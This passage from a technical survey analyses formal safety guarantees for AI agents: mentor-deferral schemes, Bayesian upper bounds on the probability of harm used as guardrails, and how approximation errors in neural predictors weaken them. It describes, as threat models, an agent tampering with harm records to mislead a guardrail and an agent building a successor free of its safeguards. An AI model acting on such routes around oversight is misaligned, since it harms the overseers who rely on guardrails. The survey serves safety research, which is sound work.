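The agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser would sometimes take that action. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the adviser. A qualified adviser never enters a trap, so the actions the agent takes itself are safe as long as it still considers the true hypothesis possible. The agent discards hypotheses that become very unlikely, which leaves a small risk of discarding the true one.

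If the agent plans over about T steps, its average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to T^(1/4). For a million steps, the first factor is about 0.03 and the second is about 32. But the worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. For ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which cancels the improvement from planning over a million steps.

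### Making novelty look dangerous

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent consider every environment a computer program can simulate, with more prior weight on shorter programs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, but they do this less and less often.

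The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that determines whether event E has just occurred. There is a constant C such that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so.

The prior includes environments that behave normally until E first happens and then give −L forever. The evidence can't count against them until E happens. Their combined weight is at least roughly 2^(−K(E)), so a large enough L makes the expected loss from triggering E outweigh any possible gain.

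The safety proof requires the prior to include only these pessimistic environments, not the true one. The paper's other main theorem is about performance and assumes that the prior also includes the true environment. Under that assumption, the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while deferring to mentors less and less often.

A larger L extends one theorem to more complex events but weakens the performance bound in the other. To cover an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as many as a dozen characters of text, L has to be at least 2¹⁰⁰, even if C is zero. The performance bound includes a term of 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), so with L that large it is vacuous for at least about the first 10¹⁸³ steps. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

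Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid a useful result that requires an event no mentor can bring about. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

### What the mentor has to provide

| Source | What the mentor must do | What the agent's performance approaches | Requests for help in T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms |
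|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | The mentor's safety | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | The mentor's total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | The best possible reward | T^(1/4) |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the event to be avoided | At least the best mentor's reward | T^(2/3) |

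None of these guarantees compensates for a dangerous mentor. An agent that perfectly matches a human reviewer also matches the reviewer's risk of causing a catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen don't require mentors to recognise every catastrophe, but they do require them to know a safe action even when taking over in a situation the agent created. A person who normally drives well may not know what to do when taking the wheel halfway through a skid.

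The mentor also has to answer in time. If a guardrail screens a million actions a day, a large team of reviewers might be able to handle questions about 10,000 of them, but not 720,000. Reviewers who grow careless after too many false alarms also no longer follow a fixed policy. Training a model on the reviewers' answers doesn't remove the need for reviewers. In his essay, Christiano argues that no obvious property of a predictor guarantees good answers to questions that people can't answer themselves.

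None of these papers proves its guarantee for a deep network. Kosoy's analysis requires a finite list of hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate their agent, which is not computable, but their theorems do not cover an approximation. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues offers a more direct route to such a guarantee, because its method for avoiding catastrophe can use any learner as the default policy. A neural network could be that learner if someone could prove a limit on how often it would disagree with the mentor on any sequence of states the theorem allows. Held-out tests can't establish this limit, since they only cover sequences that resemble the test data.

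## Bayesian upper bounds on the probability of harm

Nearly every guarantee so far limits an average or a total over many actions. Bengio and colleagues instead bound the probability that one action will do harm, and a guardrail would compute this bound just before the agent acts. The method needs neither a mentor nor i.i.d. data. However, the guardrail has to weigh many theories of the world at once, one of which must be true.

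### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are 100 members, and the correct one thinks an action has a 90% chance of doing harm while the other 99 put it at 0.01%. The average is 0.91%, so a guardrail that uses the average and a 1% threshold allows the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate, 90%, blocks it, and the highest estimate can never be lower than the correct member's.

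If every member of the committee is equally likely to be right, the average, 0.91%, is the probability of harm given the evidence. But if the same action comes up every day, the guardrail makes the same mistake every day, because the same member is right each time.

If a guardrail always uses the highest estimate of the probability of harm, a single implausible theory could block every action. A Bayesian guardrail can use the posterior, which is the weight each theory has given the data, to exclude implausible theories, but it is difficult to do this without also excluding the true one.

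### The bound for i.i.d. data

The first result assumes that the observations are i.i.d., that the theories are distinct and countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that the true theory is among them with a prior weight above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate.

Write P(τ | D) for the posterior weight of theory τ given data D, h(τ) for the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action, and τ* for the true theory. The guardrail uses the "cautious" theory τ′, which has the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior weight,

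P(τ* | D) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | D) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*).

The first step holds because no theory has more weight than the true one, and the second because τ′ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the cautious theory's estimate is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed for this to hold, which could be large when harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is of a kind that does harm 10% of the time. A rival theory gives 0.1% instead, is otherwise identical to the true theory, and starts with 1,000 times as much weight. The guardrail then uses the rival's estimate, which is 100 times too low. Correcting the estimate takes about six actions of this kind, or about 60,000 actions in all, and the operator can't tell when it has been corrected.

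### The bound without i.i.d. data

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption, which is unrealistic for an agent whose learning changes its behaviour and therefore its data. Each theory now assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and the proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight.

Let wⱼ be the current weight of theory j and pⱼ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let w* and p*(z) be the same quantities for the true theory. After observing z, Bayes' rule changes the inverse weight of the truth from 1/w* to

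Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(z) / ( w* p*(z) ).

The true theory generates z, so to find the average we multiply by p*(z) and add up over all z. The p*(z) terms cancel, which leaves

average new value of 1/w* ≤ (1/w*) · Σⱼ wⱼ Σ_z pⱼ(z) = 1/w*.

The expected inverse weight can be less than 1/w* because observations that are impossible under the true theory drop out of the sum. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory assigns heads a probability of 80%, and both theories start with a weight of one half. The inverse weight of the true theory starts at 2, then rises to 2.6 after heads or falls to 1.4 after tails, so its average after one toss is still 2.

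By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at W has at most a W/λ chance of ever reaching λ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price multiplied more often than this, a trader could make money on average by buying the share and waiting. Setting λ to 1/(δP(τ*)), where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the truth, gives

Pr[ P(τ* | D) ≥ δ · P(τ*) at all times ] ≥ 1 − δ.

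If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, its weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%. This bound can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance of being 1, its only rival gives it a 100% chance, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. If a 1 appears, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.05% and stays there.

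The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. This "credible set" is always finite, and it includes every theory with a weight of at least α. So if α is below δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set

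for every action at every time.

The guarantee covers all actions at once, so while it holds, an agent that tries 10,000 actions will not find one whose probability of harm the guardrail underestimates. With probability at most δ, the true theory drops out, and the guardrail may then underestimate the probability of harm for many actions at the same time.

A weaker version of the bound needs no credible set. It equals the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by δ · P(τ*). If δ is 5% and the prior weight P(τ*) is 1 in 1,000, this division multiplies the product by 20,000, so the bound often exceeds 100%.

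### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions, the "arms" of a bandit, for up to 25 steps. Each arm has or lacks each of ten features, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The reward is the number of those features the arm has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts with equal belief in all of them. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety.

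They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails and varied the threshold for blocking an action. For the credible-set guardrail they also varied α.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm it uses | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the cheating guardrail |
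| Cautious theory (i.i.d. bound) | That of the theory with the highest product | Few | Low |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Highest in a large set | Few | Low |
| Credible set, middling α | Highest in a smaller set | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Highest among very few theories | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |

Even the cheating guardrail allows many deaths at a 10% threshold because small risks add up. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying.

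For the theorem to apply with a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The credible set then starts with all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. The limit on rewards is about 4.1, so under that theory even an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exploding. With a 10% threshold, the guardrail at first blocks every arm with three or more features. About 95% of arms have that many, and in about 57% of episodes all ten do, which ends the episode before the agent has done anything.

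A larger α makes the agent more useful, but the theorem no longer protects it. Bengio and colleagues measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, for an agent that chose arms at random without being blocked. With larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this overall figure was good because of the less dangerous actions, and the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of harm.

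### Choosing a prior

The operator has to set α below δ times the prior weight of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. This is easy in the bandit, where every theory has the same prior weight, but with a large class the operator has to guess how small the true theory's weight could be. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². A theory that covers everything that matters for harm would surely take far more than 100 bits.

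A tiny α would be less of a problem if evidence could eliminate the overly cautious theories. Suppose an action does harm 0.1% of the time, but the rate is 5% under a rival theory with equal weight. The rival drops out of the set after about 210 trials if α is 0.00005, and after about 1,600 if α is 4 × 10⁻³². But a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the action because of the rival, so those trials never take place. Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness first among six open problems. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, as Ebtekar and Cohen do for their agent.

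Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use the same inverse-posterior argument without needing to know the prior weight of the truth. They compare each theory with its own prior and keep it if

P(τ | D) > δ · P(τ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this set always contains the truth. The method also works for an uncountable class, such as all harm rates between 0 and 1, where each exact value has prior weight zero and the condition on α can't be met. A badly chosen prior makes the set larger but doesn't invalidate it. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the idea to unknown functions and finds that small changes in the prior change the set only slightly.

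For a harm predictor with a very broad class of theories, however, this set would include too many of them. For example, a theory with a prior weight of 10⁻¹² might agree with the best theories until tomorrow and then predict that every action will be catastrophic. No data count against it yet, so it stays in the set and the guardrail blocks every action tomorrow. A fixed α of 0.00005 would exclude it. Knowing roughly how much weight the true theory deserves makes it possible to set α so that the guardrail ignores such implausible theories.

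### Defining and recording harm

Every theory must also assign a probability to harm, a yes-or-no event. If harm appears in the data, the data can refute theories that predict it badly. If it doesn't, two theories can make the same predictions about every observation and differ only in what counts as harm. For instance, only one might count deleting an old log file. The two theories' relative weights then never change, and if both have enough weight, the guardrail permanently follows the stricter one. This at least prevents the guardrail from adopting an interpretation that is too lax.

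An agent may be able to tamper with the records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H = 1 means harm has occurred with a rival in which H = 1 means harm has been recorded. While the recording system works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weight doesn't change. If an agent disables the system, the records match the rival theory's predictions, and the correct theory loses weight. Suppose the correct theory gives a 99.9% chance that a chemical spill appears in the log, and two spills occur after an agent has disabled the sensor. The two false "no spill" entries reduce the correct theory's weight relative to the rival by a factor of a million, enough to remove it from a credible set with an α of 0.00005.

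The guardrail can still block the first act of tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as a harm. Until the recording system fails, both theories are in the set with a probability that approaches 1 as α shrinks. Tampering has to be recognised in advance, because after it first succeeds, the data favour the wrong theory.

### Computing the bound

Four of the other open problems concern how to build such a guardrail:

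- **Estimating the posterior.** Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it in advance, so that estimates are fast when the agent needs a decision.
- **Finding a cautious theory.** The guardrail has to search for the highest plausible estimate before each action. The credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. If α is 0.00005 and the leading theory has a weight of 10%, the set can contain up to about 46,000 theories.
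- **Using partial theories.** A complete theory of the world is too large to handle. People instead tell cautious stories about what could go wrong, and a bound that needed only such partial explanations would be more practical.
- **Specifying harm in ordinary language.** Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so a model would have to turn a written rule into an event with a probability, and allow for several interpretations.

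The sixth problem is what happens when a network only approximates the posterior, and whether an agent could learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a guardrail argument that addresses such mistakes.

In the August 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior without unlimited data, so a more powerful system could also be safer. But the exact posterior may favour a false theory if the data are limited or the true theory is missing. One of the paper's co-authors, introducing the post on LessWrong, agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

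### Is the main assumption circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned 2026 draft, argues that the bound assumes what it is supposed to establish. LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument is still worth answering. To rely on the bound, an operator must know that some theory in the class is right about everything relevant to harm. According to the draft, checking this for an open-ended system amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

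The bound assumes that one of the candidate theories is true, which is much weaker than assuming we know which one. The bandit's designers, for example, know that one of its 1,024 theories is true, but this doesn't reveal which arms will explode. Adding theories makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. In a narrow domain where engineers can list every way a machine might fail, the assumption could be quite plausible and the bound useful.

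The draft also says that the guarantee has no approximate version and is worthless if the truth is missing. This is too strong. Suppose the true theory is missing, but the class contains one that never gives any observation less than 99.9% of its true probability. The inverse-posterior argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this theory's weight after n observations is at least

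δ · (its prior weight) · 0.999ⁿ.

The theory is still in the set if α is below this value. If harm is among the observations, the true probability of harm is then at most the guardrail's estimate divided by 0.999. The last factor is about 0.37 after 1,000 observations and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. A guardrail that screens a million actions a day makes 10,000 observations in about 14 minutes, so the guarantee weakens gradually but doesn't last long.

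A more serious objection is that the assumption is probably false for open-ended systems. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, points out that an AI system is part of the world it is trying to predict, and it can't contain a perfect model of something more complex than itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that a similar problem arises when two agents learn about each other. If Alice's strategy does well against every strategy in some class, her own strategy may lie outside the class. If it does, and Bob considers only strategies in the class, he has no true theory of Alice. A guardrail and an agent that learns to predict it could be in the same position.

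A commenter on the essay replies that learning a theory doesn't always require computing its predictions. For example, a learner might need to determine whether a function returns the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network is enough to tell which function it is. Another commenter answers that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of theories that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, and it means that a bound for open-ended use has to work without the true theory.

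### Learning from the closest theories

If the class doesn't contain the true theory, the posterior may still settle on the closest one it does contain. The closest theory is the one with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average of ln(true probability / theory's probability) over observations drawn from the true distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the closest theory if the data are i.i.d., the prior gives enough weight to theories near it, and the class isn't too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that the usual condition on the prior is not enough on its own.

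Bengio and colleagues note that their i.i.d. result can be adapted in this way, but they show how the posterior can fail to settle. Suppose a coin is fair and the only two theories with any prior weight put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%. They are equally close to the truth, so their relative weight follows a random walk. After 10,000 flips, a typical imbalance of 100 between heads and tails favours one theory by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Which theory is favoured changes infinitely often. If heads means harm, the guardrail estimates the risk at 40% for long periods, although the true risk is 50%.

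Without i.i.d. data, the predictions may not even be right on average. The introductory essay describes a learner that assumes a coin with an unknown bias, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the start of each long run of heads, the learner estimates the chance of heads at about one third and corrects this slowly.

Even when the posterior does settle, the closest theory may be wrong about harm, because the divergence is an average over all observations. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions belongs to a kind that does harm half the time. Theory A assigns these actions a 0.5% risk of harm but is otherwise correct. Theory B assigns them the correct risk but predicts ordinary events slightly worse, which adds 0.001 nats per observation to its divergence. Theory A's error adds only 0.0002 nats per observation, so A is closer to the truth. If both start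 with equal weight, theory B drops out of a credible set with an α of 0.00005 after about 12,000 observations. A guardrail with a 1% threshold then allows the actions that do harm half the time.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian learning can miss the closest theory even in a simple problem. In their basic example, about half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the rest scatter randomly around the line y = 0. The models are polynomials of degree up to 50 that assume the same amount of noise everywhere. They include the line y = 0, which is the closest theory and gives the best predictions of y. But after 100 data points, the posterior favours complicated curves that predict badly.

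Their repair is to learn more slowly. The generalized posterior is proportional to

P(τ) · (probability of the data under τ)^η,

where η is a learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian learning, and at 0 the data have no effect. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. It picked about 0.4 in this example and predicted very well.

A lower learning rate would help the harm bound too. The inverse-posterior argument still works for any fixed learning rate η between 0 and 1, so the bound remains valid if the true theory is in the class. SafeBayes would need a separate proof, because it changes η in response to the data. If the class contains only the theory that is 99.9% right, the factor 0.999ⁿ becomes 0.999^(ηn). With an η of 0.4, this is about 1 in 55 after 10,000 observations instead of 1 in 22,000. However, the guardrail takes longer to discard overcautious theories. Slower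 learning also doesn't change which theory is closest, so theory A still eventually outweighs theory B. The closest theory is not generally reliable for judging rare harms. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that it is reliable only for certain tasks, such as minimising squared error in their regression problem.

### Theories that leave some things open

Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as another solution to the problem that the true hypothesis may be missing from those the agent considers. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can rule some things out and leave the rest open. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set.

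The introductory essay illustrates this with a bet. Omega, an extremely good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who doesn't think his answer affects the truth, sees a favourable bet and accepts. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. The worst case for any bet is a loss, so she declines. A harm predictor could likewise have a theory of how a payment system works but leave open which weakness a thief will try.

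Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn this idea into a learning problem. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and nature picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. Nature can respond to everything that has happened before. Let V be the best expected reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. Then

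regret over T rounds = T · V − expected total reward.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one can be true alongside a more precise one. An agent with low regret for all the true ones does at least about as well as the most useful of them guarantees. For example, a self-driving car can learn the physics of traffic without a full theory of other drivers.

For a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. They don't provide an efficient algorithm, but Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, with regret of the same order. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working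 prototype for simple problems in which actions don't affect later situations. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore restores a guarantee without requiring a complete true theory, and it offers a way to handle the partial theories that Bengio and colleagues want. But the guarantee applies to total reward, not to the probability that a particular action does harm. As in ordinary online learning, regret of order √T can exceed the total number of harmful actions when harm is rare.

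The partial theory also has to be informative about harm. If it leaves open whether an action will poison a reservoir, the worst-case probability is 100% and the guardrail has to block the action. Before the guardrail can permit an action that would be dangerous in some circumstances, somebody has to find a law that is true without exception and strong enough to rule out the harm. Such laws exist for some machines, but for an agent that can write software and talk to people, they may be almost as hard to find as a complete theory.

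## Networks that only approximate the Bayesian predictor

Bengio and colleagues leave open how much damage could result if a neural network only approximates the posterior used in their harm bound. Work from 2026 partly answers this question for networks trained to predict sequences.

### How log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a program creates each training sequence by picking an environment ν with probability w(ν) and then generating the sequence from ν. A network sees only the sequences and learns to predict each next symbol. Its penalty is the log loss, log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared.

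For example, half the training sequences might come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After one head, the first coin has a posterior probability of 80%, so a Bayesian puts the chance of another head at 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. This is also how often a second head follows in the training data. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the network's average loss is lowest if it predicts 68% too, although it is trained only on the sequences, with no description of the coins or Bayes' rule.

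In general, as Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture

mix(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summing over environments ν,

where ν(x) is the probability that ν generates the sequence x. If net(x) is the probability that the network gives to x, then

average log loss = H + KL(mix‖net).

H is the entropy of the mixture, the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve. The second term, the approximation gap η, is the network's excess loss in bits, added up over a whole sequence. If η is zero, the network predicts exactly as the mixture does on every sequence that can occur in training. Even then, it returns only the posterior average probability of harm, whereas the bound of Bengio and colleagues uses the highest plausible estimate.

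Solomonoff induction uses the broadest mixture of this kind. It includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives each a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, but researchers have trained networks to approximate it, using sequences generated by random programs of limited length and running time.

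### How a small gap can hide large errors

Li and Teng measure how well a network predicts in a single environment by its total squared error. At each step they add up the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible symbol. They then average over sequences from that environment and add up the steps. For the exact mixture, the total is at most ln 2 · log₂(1/w), where w is the environment's prior weight, however long the sequence is. For a network with gap η, they prove

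total squared error ≤ 1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

If w is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and η is 0.001 bits, then log₂(1/w) is 20 but η/w is about 1,049. The exact mixture's total error is at most 14, while the network's could be in the hundreds.

An example with a rare prefix proves that errors this large are possible. Suppose the environment always produces the same sequence of zeros and ones, starting with a prefix that no other environment produces. The prefix then has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture. Suppose also that a network matches the mixture exactly, except that some of its predictions after the prefix are replaced with 50%. Each replacement adds one bit of loss, but only in the roughly one training sequence in a million that starts with the prefix, so a gap of 0.001 bits allows 1,048 replacements. In the rare environment the prefix always appears, and each replacement adds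 a squared error of ½, for a total of 524.

For a harm predictor, the prefix might be the first signs of an unusual attack on a reservoir's control system, after which every proposed action is harmful. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would still block an action if the network put the probability of harm at 50%, so the network must underestimate harm by more than that to be dangerous. If the exact mixture gives harm a probability of 1, lowering the prediction to 1% adds log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, of loss. A gap of 0.001 bits is then enough for the guardrail to pass 157 harmful actions in a row. With a threshold of one in a million, which is 10,000 times as strict, each miss adds 19.9 bits and the guardrail can still pass 52, about a third as many.

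In Solomonoff induction, the penalty η/w is proportional to η · 2ᴷ. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow errors of order η · 2ᴷ, no matter how small η is. For an environment that takes 100 bits to describe and an η of 0.001, the penalty is about 10²⁷, ignoring constants.

The construction deliberately puts all the network's error in the worst possible place, and there is no evidence that ordinary training does the same. But training does little to reduce errors in rare environments, because those environments contribute so little to the average loss.

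### Average performance and shifted priors

Li and Teng also show that the network's excess squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most ln 2 · η, or 0.0007 in the example. An error of 524 in the rare environment is consistent with this bound because the environment's weight is one in a million, so the error adds only 0.0005 to the average. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as training can therefore make such a network look almost perfect.

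Another theorem covers uses in which the mix of environments changes. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, then

average excess squared error ≤ ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )²,

compared with the best predictor for the new mix. With an η of 0.001, the bound is about 5.8 for a C of 100. It is about 940 if the network meets nothing but the rare environment, which makes C equal to 2²⁰.

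Developers can use this theorem to protect against harms they know about. If they devote 1% of training to simulated attacks on reservoirs, C is at most 100 for that family of attacks, however rare it was before. The bound for the family is then 5.8, provided η is still 0.001 on the new training mixture. However, they must first think of the family and simulate it realistically. The bound is an average over the family, so the network may still predict badly for an unusual attack within it.

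Li and Teng suggest two other repairs:

- **Measure the gap by category.** If developers label training sequences by type, they can minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average. The network doesn't need the labels when it is in use.
- **Penalise large surprises more.** Training on the square of each sequence's log loss replaces η/w in the bound with √(η/w), which is about 32 in the example instead of 1,049. But η is then the excess of the squared loss, and the bound grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

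With limited data, η can be infinite, because a network may give zero probability to an event that happened to be missing from its training data. Li and Teng show that the average guarantee for squared error still holds in this case, with a sampling term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof is extremely slow, because it depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For sequences of 100 fair coin flips, the term only begins to shrink after roughly 2²⁰⁰ training sequences.

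### Agents that plan with the network

An agent that uses a network to choose its actions determines which of the network's predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the results of Li and Teng to this case, where one policy generates the training data and the agent follows another when deployed. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any combination of history and action more common than it was in training. The penalty can then be of order κη/w. If the agent always takes an action that appeared in only 1 in 1,000 training episodes, κ is 1,000 and the penalty of 1,049 becomes about a million.

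The two kinds of rarity multiply only when they affect the same prediction. Suppose one server in a million loses its backups when somebody runs a certain command, and 1 in 1,000 training episodes includes that command. If there is no evidence so far that the server is unusual, all those episodes are relevant and only the factor of 1,000 applies, though the exact mixture can't predict the loss either. But if the server can already be identified from a log entry, only one training episode in a billion contains both the entry and the command, so the network's prediction could be badly wrong where the exact mixture's would be right. Suwandi proves that in Solomonoff induction, the full product can occur in infinitely many environments, up to a constant factor, even if the predictor is computable.

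For decisions, Suwandi bounds the error in an agent's expected return, which can be any quantity between 0 and 1. If the return is 1 when an episode ends in harm and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of harm. For every c ≥ 1,

| network's value − mixture's value | ≤ δ(c) + √( (ln 2 / 2) · cη ).

The coverage term δ(c) is the chance that the agent, after some history, takes an action that is more than c times as common under its policy as in training. If η is 0.001 bits, c is 10 and δ(c) is 1%, the estimated probability of harm could be wrong by about 7 percentage points. Reducing the error to one in a million would require an η of about 3 × 10⁻¹² bits, even if the agent behaved exactly as in training.

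The square root makes this bound loose for some large errors. For example, if the mixture puts the probability of harm at 1% per episode and the network puts it at one in a million, the network's gap must be at least 0.12 bits. An η of 0.001 therefore rules out this error, as long as the agent behaves as it did in training.

Even an η of zero doesn't limit the network's error on actions that never occur in training, because log loss counts only predictions made during training. In one of Suwandi's examples, the training policy always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time. An untried action would succeed 90% of the time, but the network predicts 10%. The network's η is zero, and the agent never discovers the error because it keeps choosing the safe action. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent will try a harmful action if the network predicts a good result. Similarly,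 *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that log loss doesn't determine a model's predictions for prompts that have zero probability in training, so those predictions depend on the architecture.

Planning can also lead an agent to a rare mistake by the network. Suppose each episode has 20 yes-or-no choices, which the training policy makes at random. Every combination succeeds 50% of the time, except answering "no" 20 times, which succeeds 25% of the time. The network predicts 75% for that combination and is correct about the others. The combination occurs in about one training episode in a million, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. But the agent chooses it every time, because it has the highest predicted chance of success.

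### Deferring to a mentor

The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen hands control to a mentor when its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, on a scale from −L to 1. If a network estimates this reward, the agent may defer at the wrong times. Suwandi shows that the exact and approximate agents are certain to make the same decision if the exact value differs from the threshold by more than

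(L + 1) · b + planning error,

where b is the largest error that the value bound allows for any policy the agent considers.

With an L of 1,000 and an η of 0.001 bits, b is at least 0.0186, so the margin is at least 18.6. The expected reward can never be more than 2 above the threshold, so an agent that raises its threshold by this margin always defers to the mentor. It never misses a deferral, but the guarantee can't cover any decision to continue without the mentor. At this L, the guarantee can cover such decisions only if η is below about 0.00001 bits, and L may need to be far larger than 1,000.

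The guarantee is weaker after unusual histories, which are often when an agent most needs a mentor. If a history occurs in a fraction p of training episodes, the gap for the rest of the episode can be as large as η/p. For a history that occurs once in a million episodes, an η of 0.001 allows a gap of 1,000 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing. Suwandi proves that this weakening is unavoidable, since the network's whole error may lie in what follows that one history.

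Deferring at the right times isn't enough for safety either. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and action A succeeds only in the first and action B only in the second. The exact agent is indifferent and picks A. If the network slightly overrates B, the approximate agent picks B. Neither agent defers, and η can be as small as we like. Yet in the first environment, the exact agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails.

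### Approximating the posterior itself

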